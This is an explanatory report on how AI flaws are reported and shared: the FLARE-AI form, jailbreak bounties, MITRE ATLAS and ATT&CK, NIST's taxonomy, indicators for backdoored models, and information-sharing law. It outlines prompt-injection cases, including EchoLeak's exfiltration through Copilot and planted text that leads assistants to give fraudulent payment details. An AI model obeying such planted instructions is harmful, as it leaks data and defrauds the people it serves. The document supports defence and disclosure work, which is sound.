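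FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the shared report and some of the infrastructure. It is a free, open-source form that lets a finder describe a flaw once and send the report to many recipients. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that the number of fields varied widely.

| Reporting system | AI systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields |
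|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| AVID | Any | 6 | 13–19 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| OECD | Any | 7 | 29 |
| Google, AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Any | 9 | 10 |
| AIAAIC | Any | 9 | 10 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
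| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 |
| CISA, security incidents | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

A researcher who reported one flaw to Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) would have to complete at least 30 fields, many of which cover the same information in different words. The forms also use different categories for flaws and harms, so the answers are hard to combine.

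Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine had a route to public disclosure. Eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms collected information on whether the finder had already published the flaw, which recipients consider essential for deciding how urgent it is.

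Two entries limit the comparison. The OECD entry is a proposed framework rather than a public form. The CISA entry is a form for organisations reporting incidents, while CISA takes vulnerability reports, including anonymous ones, through a separate route. The general finding that the forms are incompatible holds without these two entries.

Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, and even more did not know about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Several years earlier, Spring and colleagues had already found no clear line of communication between academics who study machine-learning flaws and the people who run the systems. FLARE-AI therefore includes a list of 15 reporting systems and when to use each.

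### What finders and recipients wanted

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, six for projects that collect AI incidents and risks, and four for coordinators. The rest came from safety groups, bug bounty platforms and other organisations such as the OECD. Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

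Finders wanted a short form, and recipients wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore requires little information and shows further questions only when they are relevant. The consultation led to other changes. Finders can choose "unknown" if they cannot identify the model. They rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a flaw such as flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to one person but matter a great deal across millions. The "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations" because the original wording sounded as if the finder were admitting wrongdoing.

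Security researchers also raised the problem of duplicate reports. Many people may report the same jailbreak with slightly different wording, and software that looks for exact matches will treat each report as new. The researchers suggested comparing reports by meaning. That would help, but two prompts that look alike may work for different reasons, so a person would still have to check the close matches.

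### How FLARE-AI works

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions determine whether a report describes a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet abused would be a vulnerability, while a medical chatbot that might accidentally give dangerous advice would be a hazard. The boundary between the two is not very firm, because someone with bad intent could exploit almost any flaw.

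A finder who answers "yes" to the third question is directed to the proper authorities instead of continuing with the normal submission. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even when the purpose is to report it. Of the 12 systems in the survey, Longpre and colleagues list only the AI Incident Database as offering guidance on this, though Google directs such reports to a separate channel.

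The six core required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Elsewhere Longpre and colleagues put the number at six to eight. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably does not have to be a name. Other optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, supporting files and plans for publication.

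FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file in JSON, a common text format that gives each piece of information a label software can read. A second version, in JSON-LD, adds links between the pieces, such as between a model and its developer. This version uses a public vocabulary for general terms such as "author" and its own for terms specific to AI.

A sample report in the paper shows why recipients still need to read the description. The report describes how a finder extracted a layer of weights from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by querying them. But the structured field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, so software that relied on that field would file the report under the wrong model. The report also lists the flaw as having caused real-world harm, although the finder discovered it through testing.

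Finders can download the file and handle the reporting themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests the developer of any model named in the report, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. It sends reports through a direct software connection if the recipient has one and by email otherwise.

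One direct connection is to VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC and the AI incident team review what arrives and, if a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A finder who wants CISA to act may also have to report through VINCE-NT, CISA's own successor to VINCE, which it planned to launch in September 2026. According to a notice on CERT/CC's form, CISA will accept vulnerability reports only through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

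Sending one report to many places can create duplicates, since a developer may receive one copy from FLARE-AI and another from CERT/CC. Each report has a unique identifier, so recipients can match the copies if they keep it. But if two finders discover the same flaw independently, their reports will have different identifiers. FLARE-AI does not store reports on a server by default, which protects finders but leaves it with no central collection to search for matches.

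### Translating reports for CVE, CWE and AVID

Longpre and colleagues designed the reports so that they can be converted into the formats that existing organisations use. For a security flaw such as prompt injection or model extraction, a report includes the attack vector, the privileges required, any user interaction and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is most of the information needed to calculate a CVSS score. A section on responsible factors corresponds to CWE types, such as CWE-20 for poor input validation. A CNA could use this information to prepare a CVE record, though it would still have to decide whether the flaw qualifies.

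The report's harm categories map onto the AVID database's divisions of security, ethics and performance, and the system's name goes into AVID's list of affected models. CERT/CC can receive a version compatible with its vulnerability notes, and CISA can receive one that shows whether attackers have exploited the flaw and whether anyone has fixed it.

The conversion works best for facts such as dates, models and versions, and is less reliable for labels. FLARE-AI takes its flaw types from OWASP's Top 10 lists, whose labels do not closely match those of CWE or AVID. Finders also may not know what caused a flaw. Academics in the consultation doubted that an outsider could tell whether a closed model's training data or its instructions had produced a behaviour. Recipients should therefore treat the CWE type and severity in a converted report as the finder's suggestions and keep the original description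 beside them.

### Whether it has helped

Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster decisions or more repairs, and they leave this to future work. The sessions with security researchers identified confusing terms and missing options in the form, but nobody compared how long reporting a flaw took with and without the form. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European.

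FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, and no figures on its use appear to be public. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave called it "early-stage" and said it depends on developers choosing to engage. Several organisations have promised to connect to it, and staff from CERT/CC, Google and Hugging Face helped write the paper, which should help. But if nobody checks the inbox, a well-formatted report will get no more attention than Barton-Cooper's email did. The most useful statistics would be how many recipients reply, how soon, and how often a report to one developer leads another to fix its model.

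### Bounties and publication dates

The UK government has encouraged developers to open their own channels for reporting jailbreaks. *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 post by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how far software disclosure methods can work for AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post's two authors broadly welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched.

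Professional Security says the post's suggested principles draw on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software disclosure and on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The post distinguishes bounty programmes, which reward people for finding ways past safeguards, from disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them. The distinction is useful because a developer that does not want to pay for jailbreaks can still accept reports of them. But reporting a flaw to one developer's programme does not warn other developers, and if the programme comes with a permanent NDA, the finder may be unable to warn them.

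Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. They also want developers to publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks. A jailbreak that one company considers extremely serious may barely interest another. Anthropic has published a shared severity framework for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but most other kinds of harm have no equivalent.

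For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, so both could benefit from such a body. Even so, the clearinghouse would deal with two problems that a better form cannot solve. Developers grade the flaws in their own systems, and a finder may have to choose between getting a reward and warning everyone affected.

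AI flaws have no agreed waiting period before publication. Cattell and colleagues cite the "divergence attack" on ChatGPT, whose discoverers told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, the standard period in software. Adversa waited 78 days. For a shared flaw, a fixed date known to everyone is better than waiting for the last repair, which may never come. The finder can still decide how much to publish. If some models remain vulnerable to a weapons jailbreak, the finder could announce that the jailbreak exists and name the affected models, but hold back the prompts.

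### Legal protection for researchers

Finding a jailbreak usually means trying to make a model produce something its developer forbids, so the research may violate the terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour with their disclosure programmes, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour may not clearly cover jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them. One company's promise also does not bind another, so a researcher who tests the same prompt on five companies' models may have a safe harbour with only some of them.

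In July 2026, agencies from several countries, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, published guidance on running vulnerability disclosure programmes (NSA, 2026). It includes safe-harbour language that companies can use, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The guidance is meant for software manufacturers and online service providers, and it recommends using coordinators such as CISA where a company's own programme is not enough (WaterISAC, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026). AI developers provide online services, so they could adopt the safe-harbour language and state that it covers jailbreaks.

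Legislation is moving slowly. *Policy Pulse* reports that an amendment before the UK Parliament would require the government to consider, within a year, whether good-faith researchers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The amendment would not create the defence. Two earlier attempts at reform failed in 2024 and 2025. In Germany, computer scientists have called for a change to the criminal code so that hacking offences require a specific intent to cause harm. According to the group, Poland, Belgium and Portugal already have a secure legal basis for good-faith research.

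In the United States, researchers have asked the Copyright Office to renew an exemption that lets them get around copy protection to study security. If it agrees, the exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030. These laws concern unauthorised access and copy protection, but a researcher who types a jailbreak into their own chatbot account may have broken only the developer's terms. A clear promise from each developer would probably help that researcher more than any of the proposed reforms.

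## Cataloguing attackers' techniques against AI

Attackers do not always need to exploit a flaw. The security company Zenity describes malware called SesameOp that received its commands through an AI provider's programming interface. The interface worked as intended, so its makers had nothing to patch and a CNA had no reason to assign a CVE ID. Defenders still benefit from knowing the method, because they might otherwise mistake the malware's traffic for an employee using an AI service.

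A threat catalogue includes methods that no vulnerability list would. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI, lists one such technique, in which an attacker reads a company's research papers to find out which models it uses and so train a similar model to practise on. The company could publish less, but there is no software flaw for it to fix.

### What ATLAS contains

MITRE and Microsoft launched the catalogue in 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity. They called it the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and it became ATLAS the following year. ATLAS borrows its structure of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK. It was small at first, with 30 techniques and 15 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) release notes.

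MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly since autumn 2025. Its *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques that September. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, or 170 including sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The training organisation EC-Council also counts 16 tactics, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

Much of the growth concerns AI agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, contributed to the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. In October 2025 MITRE also added a tactic for lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one system moves on to others. According to MITRE ATLAS (2026), agents are attractive targets for this because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

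The case studies show how attackers combine techniques. In one described by Zenity Labs, an outsider takes control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without breaking into anyone's account. When an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, text planted by the attacker makes it give a fraudulent answer. The employee may then pay the attacker, even though no data has left the company.

ATLAS includes demonstrations as well as real attacks, so each technique now has a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. A defender with little time should probably deal with realized techniques first. The labels also make the catalogue's growth easier to interpret, since a new entry may come from a laboratory rather than a real incident.

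### Collecting incidents

To learn about more real incidents, MITRE set up the Secure AI project in 2024 with member companies of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the project was meant to speed up communication about AI vulnerabilities through incident sharing. Companies send MITRE the details of an incident, and MITRE anonymises them and shares them with other participants, much as an ISAC would.

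Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report embarrassing incidents. But the reporting form may discourage them, because it is the longest of those that Longpre and colleagues compared. Outsiders also cannot tell from the public case studies how many confidential reports MITRE receives.

By May 2026 the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to ATLAS, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and HCA Healthcare. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has begun to publish rapid-response reports on major incidents. It has also written code that simulates a prompt injection against a company's chatbot, so that defenders can check whether they would notice one.

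MITRE studied several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. The team mapped each incident to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these could stop several attacks, even if each exploits a different bug.

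### Why MITRE keeps two catalogues

Cunningham and Dotter say that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI". Even so, ATLAS overlaps heavily with ATT&CK. Fourteen of its 16 tactics and some of its techniques have cross-references to ATT&CK.

The other two tactics exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches a model, whether by querying a public service, using a product built on the model or obtaining the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation that depends on the model, such as poisoning it or training a copy on which to test doctored inputs. The attacker can do some of this work on their own computer, where the victim cannot detect it.

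The catalogues also use different evidence. ATT&CK draws largely on reports of real intrusions, while ATLAS, as MITRE describes it, also draws on realistic demonstrations by security researchers. This difference was probably more important in 2020, when few attacks on AI were known outside laboratories and a list held to ATT&CK's usual standard would have been very short.

The separation became less strict in 2026. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists two of the new entries, Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. A security team that uses only ATT&CK can therefore record a prompt injection under a specific technique number.

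"AI-enabled" techniques are a different subject, because the attacker uses AI but may be attacking an ordinary network. For example, Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for misusing its Claude models and found that they had used AI for every tactic then in ATT&CK. This is evidence of how criminals work, but only weak evidence of flaws in AI systems. Anyone who counts AI entries in ATT&CK to measure attacks on AI will need to separate them from attacks that only use AI.

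ATT&CK has moved closer to ATLAS in subject, but their structures now differ more. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding from defences, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging them. ATLAS's July data still had a single Defense Evasion tactic. An organisation that combines records from both catalogues therefore has to decide which of the two ATT&CK tactics fits each ATLAS Defense Evasion entry.

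### EchoLeak in both catalogues

EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, shows how much the catalogues overlap. The table gives one reasonable mapping, based on the tactics' definitions and on the assumption that the attacker first tries different wordings on their own Copilot account.

| Step | ATLAS tactic | Closest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tests wordings on Copilot | AI Model Access | None |
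| The attacker writes an email suited to the model | AI Attack Staging | Resource Development |
| The email reaches the employee's mailbox | Initial Access | Initial Access |
| Its wording gets past the prompt injection filter | Defense Evasion | Stealth |
| Copilot follows the instructions | Execution | Execution |
| Copilot gathers internal documents | Collection | Collection |
| The browser sends out the details in an image address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

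Only the test on Copilot has no counterpart in ATT&CK. Preparing the email has a partial counterpart, since Resource Development includes generating content, but ATT&CK has no tactic for tailoring an attack to a particular model. ATT&CK covers the other five steps at this level of detail. The attack depends on Copilot obeying the email, but ATT&CK had no technique named for that step before October 2026.

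Even when the tactics match, they can lead analysts to the wrong defence. An analyst using ATT&CK might record the EchoLeak email as phishing, for which a common remedy is training staff to recognise suspicious messages. That training would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack did not need to fool the employee. The Execution tactic also fits the attack only loosely in both catalogues, because Copilot followed instructions in plain English and ran none of the attacker's code.

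One of ATLAS's more specific techniques for attacks of this kind is to plant a prompt through a public-facing application, for example inside an invoice or screenshot that an AI system will later read. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, lists the technique under both Initial Access and Persistence, presumably because planted text can stay in place until an agent retrieves it. The entry's example is an exercise on Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. A company that knows this technique would look for every way that text from strangers can reach its agents, including email, support requests and shared files.

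The links from attacks to defences are less complete. PromptRiskDB shows no defence connected to ATLAS's entry for indirect prompt injection, and neither does MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, a page in MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods. Security teams can use ATLAS to name an attack, but they may have to look elsewhere for ways to respond.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST takes a more academic approach in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that supplied the attack types for Maugeri's count of CVE records. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines terms and classifies attacks rather than setting out the steps of an intrusion. It first separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its results, misusing it or extracting private information.

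OECD notes that each category comes with methods of reducing the risk and an assessment of their limits. The assessment helps a developer choose a defence, since a method that works in one experiment may fail against an attacker who knows about it. ATLAS is more useful for investigating an incident, because its case studies show what an attacker may have done before and after it.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), written for Japan's AI Safety Institute, compares the NIST and ATLAS schemes. It describes NIST's as thorough but repetitive, because the same method can serve several goals. Model poisoning has three NIST numbers, and the entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks from different points of view. The paper instead classifies attacks by technical method. Its prompt injection category corresponds to six NIST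 categories and four ATLAS techniques, so converting a record from one scheme to another requires judgement, as it does with CWE, OWASP and AVID.

Kiribuchi and colleagues found gaps in both schemes. Neither had an entry for adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to make a model behave harmfully. ATLAS also had no entry for property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a disease. NIST covered that attack but omitted code injection, in which a model file contains malicious code. This comparison predates most of ATLAS's recent growth, so some of the gaps may have closed.

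NIST published a draft of the next edition (Hamin et al., 2026) on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. Like earlier editions, the draft is meant to give other standards a common language. But it uses "SI", short for the US administration's new term "Super Intelligence", while ATLAS, CWE and most other schemes still use "AI". The change does not affect the categories, though it could make the document harder to find.

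### Finding an attack on your own systems

To find out whether someone has used a known technique against a company, analysts look for indicators of compromise, traces such as the address of a criminal's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the indicators that exist for AI and found few.

Their clearest examples are four files from two accounts on Hugging Face, each identified by a SHA-1 hash, a type of digital fingerprint. The security company ReversingLabs had found the files and an internet address associated with them. These indicators work well against ordinary malware packed inside a model file, because a scanner can block the file or the address. They would help less against a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor need not contact any server.

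Because an ordinary hash matches only exact copies, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest methods that give similar files similar fingerprints. One of these, deep hashing, converts features of a model, such as patterns in its weights and architecture, into a string of ones and zeros. Analysts then compare two models by counting the positions where their strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. With 64-digit strings, unrelated models would differ in about 32 positions if the digits behaved like coin tosses, so a difference of only three would suggest a close relationship.

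The review also proposes fuzzy hashing and TLSH for AI, but does not test them on models. Malware analysts already use these methods to find modified versions of a file. The main difficulty is likely to be false alarms, because a backdoored model may differ very little from the original. A search for the backdoored version would then also find the original and many harmless descendants. Similarity matching cannot show that a model has a backdoor, but it could narrow down which models to test, especially where developers have not recorded a model's origins.

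Defenders could share examples of malicious prompts to help counter prompt injection, but the quality of existing collections varies. Krawczyk and colleagues report that HiddenLayer evaluated such datasets and recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected five. One of the rejected sets has 602,000 examples but no labels showing which are attacks. A detector trained on poor labels could block ordinary requests or learn to recognise only the tricks that were popular in one contest.

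Coverage of deployment, when people are using a system, is also weak. EchoLeak and the GitLab and Amazon flaws all depended on how a finished model was connected to other software. AVID concentrates on flaws that arise during development, and it had only 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed it. ATLAS covers deployment better, particularly since it added agent techniques. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the two most mature sources. The database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, though many of its records lack details such as the cause of the failure.

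Krawczyk and colleagues also cite a study of 500 attacks in a dataset named after ATLAS. Only 11.2 percent of the attacks targeted deployment, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. ATLAS itself has 57 case studies, so most of the 500 must have come from elsewhere, and researchers may have studied models more than the products around them.

### Sending indicators in STIX

Security tools often exchange threat information in a format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). A STIX file describes objects, such as a file, an internet address or an attack technique, and the links between them. An indicator object contains a pattern for the recipient's software to search for.

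STIX can already represent the ATLAS catalogue. An example from the threat-intelligence company dogesec does this in STIX 2.1, using an object type that MITRE created for its own matrices. A company can therefore send another organisation a suspicious file, link it to an ATLAS technique and name the case study it resembles.

Model hashes fit STIX just as well, because a model's weights are stored in files and STIX has a standard field for file hashes. The field also accepts TLSH fingerprints. However, a STIX pattern can only check whether a value matches exactly or fits a text pattern, not whether two fingerprints are similar. The recipient needs separate software for that comparison, and both sides have to agree on how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Sharing hashes works only for models that people download.

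Malicious prompts fit STIX 2.1 less well, because it has no standard object for a prompt, a model or a conversation. A pattern can search the body of an email, which would be enough for an attack sent by email, as EchoLeak was, but STIX has no equivalent field for text that someone types into a chatbot or hides in a support request. Organisations can define extensions to STIX, and one for prompts would not be hard to write. However, tools that do not support the extension could not search its contents, so it would be useful only if many suppliers adopted the same one.

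Even with an agreed extension, an exact prompt would be an easily evaded indicator because an attacker can reword it in seconds. Sharing it carries the same risk as putting a full jailbreak in a vulnerability report. STIX files can include markings that limit who may receive them, but these only work if recipients respect them. For most recipients, it would be safer and more useful to send the ATLAS technique, a description of how the prompt works, and the action it tried to trigger, such as loading an image from an unfamiliar address.

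## Sharing threat information between organisations

A common format such as STIX makes a warning easier to send, but each organisation still has to decide whether sending it is worth the risk. Suppose a bank finds an invoice with hidden text that tells its AI assistant to change a supplier's payment details. The bank can block the invoice without telling anyone. A warning would mostly help other banks, so the bank has little reason to send one unless it expects them to warn it of attacks they see first. An ISAC makes such exchanges routine and sets rules for who may see the information.

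### What members gain and what they risk

The main benefit is time, because a bank that hears about the invoice in the morning can search its own mail for similar text before its assistant reads any. The centre's analysts can also see patterns that a single member would miss. For example, strange invoices at five banks in a week suggest a campaign, whereas a single one may be a mistake. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a post by the centre for information technology companies, says a key role of an ISAC is to look at all threats together and tell members which to deal with first. Centres also exchange warnings with each other through the National Council of ISACs and have established ways to exchange sensitive intelligence with the government.

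The risks of sharing threat information are mostly legal and commercial. A report of an attack may show that a company's defences failed, which could help a customer who sues or a regulator who investigates. If the government holds a copy, a journalist may be able to request it. Competitors who regularly exchange information may also face antitrust claims.

Sharing information about AI flaws adds some risks. The evidence of a prompt injection is often a conversation or an internal document, which may contain personal data or trade secrets. A developer that explains how a jailbreak got past its filters also reveals to its competitors how those filters work.

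Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains, to control who sees a report. Red restricts information to the people in the exchange. Amber lets recipients tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them tell their wider community, and clear allows publication. However, the labels would not stop a court from demanding the information.

### What the 2015 Act protects

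In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risks of sharing threat information. People often call the law "CISA 2015". It has the same initials as the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets companies share information about threats and defences with each other and with the federal government. It protects them from antitrust liability and other lawsuits over the sharing. The shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, but companies must remove personal details from it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that regulators cannot use the information in proceedings against the company that shared it, and that the protection is stronger for information sent through channels designated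 by the Department of Homeland Security.

One government channel is Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security tools, which then receive indicators automatically. The Congressional Research Service says most of these indicators come from government agencies, though companies can contribute too. The programme uses STIX, so it could carry the hash of a backdoored weight file. Descriptions of how an attack works are better suited to a written report, which can also receive the Act's protections.

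The Act does not specifically address AI. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, so it should cover an attack like EchoLeak. But the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and many jailbreaks may fall under that exclusion. A developer therefore cannot be sure that the Act protects it when it warns a competitor about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons.

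In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel argues that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but should still be updated. Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He gives the example of a distillation attack, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Evidence of such an attack might be a pattern of ordinary-looking queries from many accounts rather than a malicious file or a hostile internet address.

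This uncertainty seems to discourage sharing. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports that multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO's experts also considered uncertainty over liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. The GAO assessment is mainly about using AI for attack and defence, so it is only indirect evidence about flaws in AI systems, but a company's lawyers would probably have similar concerns about sharing either kind of information.

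### Whether the Act is in force

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice, according to dates that Bureaucracy Times takes from CISA's guidance.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force after a first extension |
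| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force after two more extensions |

The latest extension came in a temporary spending law that took effect in September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

A longer renewal has support from both parties and from the Trump administration. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any long-term renewal to include limits on officials who pressure social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. In November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension.

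The lapses do not seem to have stopped companies that already shared information from doing so. Data Protection Report (2025) says sharing continued during the first lapse, although companies had to reassess their legal risks. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

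New organisations matter more to threat sharing in AI than in banking, for example, because many AI developers lack the relationships and sharing agreements that banks have had decades to build. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan lawful sharing over the long term. A young AI company therefore has a good reason to delay joining its first exchange, and its absence would not show up as a drop in sharing.

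### The proposed AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the work with the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department.

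Under the same plan, agencies were to use existing mechanisms to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies. The plan therefore proposed a new organisation for threat warnings but no new public list of flaws. An AI-ISAC could send a private warning that refers to a CVE ID, as other ISACs do.

At an industry event in February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described the proposal for an AI information-sharing centre as a "pre-decisional memo" still moving through the government, with several options open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no timetable. Officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership and to avoid duplicating private groups. Cybersecurity Dive reports a concern from the same event that industry would set up a parallel group if the government got the design wrong.

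Ten months later, neither DHS nor its partners appear to have announced a launch, a host organisation or rules for membership. President Trump's AI task force has taken up some of the same questions. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says its members met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information. The discussions created no new legal protection.

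CISA's role in this work is unclear. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force have left out CISA, and that experts fear the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA already has relationships with those operators and helped plan the AI-ISAC. If the task force sets up a separate arrangement, two government bodies may ask companies for the same reports.

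### Whether AI needs its own centre

IT-ISAC thinks the government should use the existing centres instead. It points out that attackers use many methods, including phishing and custom malware, and that none of these has its own ISAC. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and in dedicated forums, and other centres also monitor these threats. Each centre also knows its own industry, so it can adapt advice to a hospital or a power company. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through these centres.

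The argument is strong for attacks that merely use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fraudulent email needs much the same advice whether a person or a model wrote it. It would gain little from hearing about the email from a second centre, and it might have to pay a second fee. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and the government's attention, but its point about duplication is sound.

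The comparison with phishing works less well for attacks on AI systems, because the developer of a widely used model can fix a flaw for everybody, and no supplier can do that for phishing. To understand the flaw, the developer needs to hear from customers in many industries. Suppose the same hidden instruction misleads an assistant at a hospital, a bank and an electricity company. If each organisation reports it to its own industry's centre, each centre has only one unusual case. The centres can share their cases through the National Council of ISACs, but an analyst would first have to recognise that the three products run on the same model.

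AI developers also belong to no single sector, and their models run in all of them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector. The government does not currently treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, but *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for this designation, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give developers access to more federal services, but would not by itself connect them to the hospitals and banks where their models fail.

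The best practical reason for a new centre is probably that few people are good at determining whether a model is backdoored, how often an injection works and which other models are vulnerable. It would be wasteful for every sector's centre to hire its own team to do this. A single team could test each flaw, tell the developers and write a warning that the existing centres adapt for their members.

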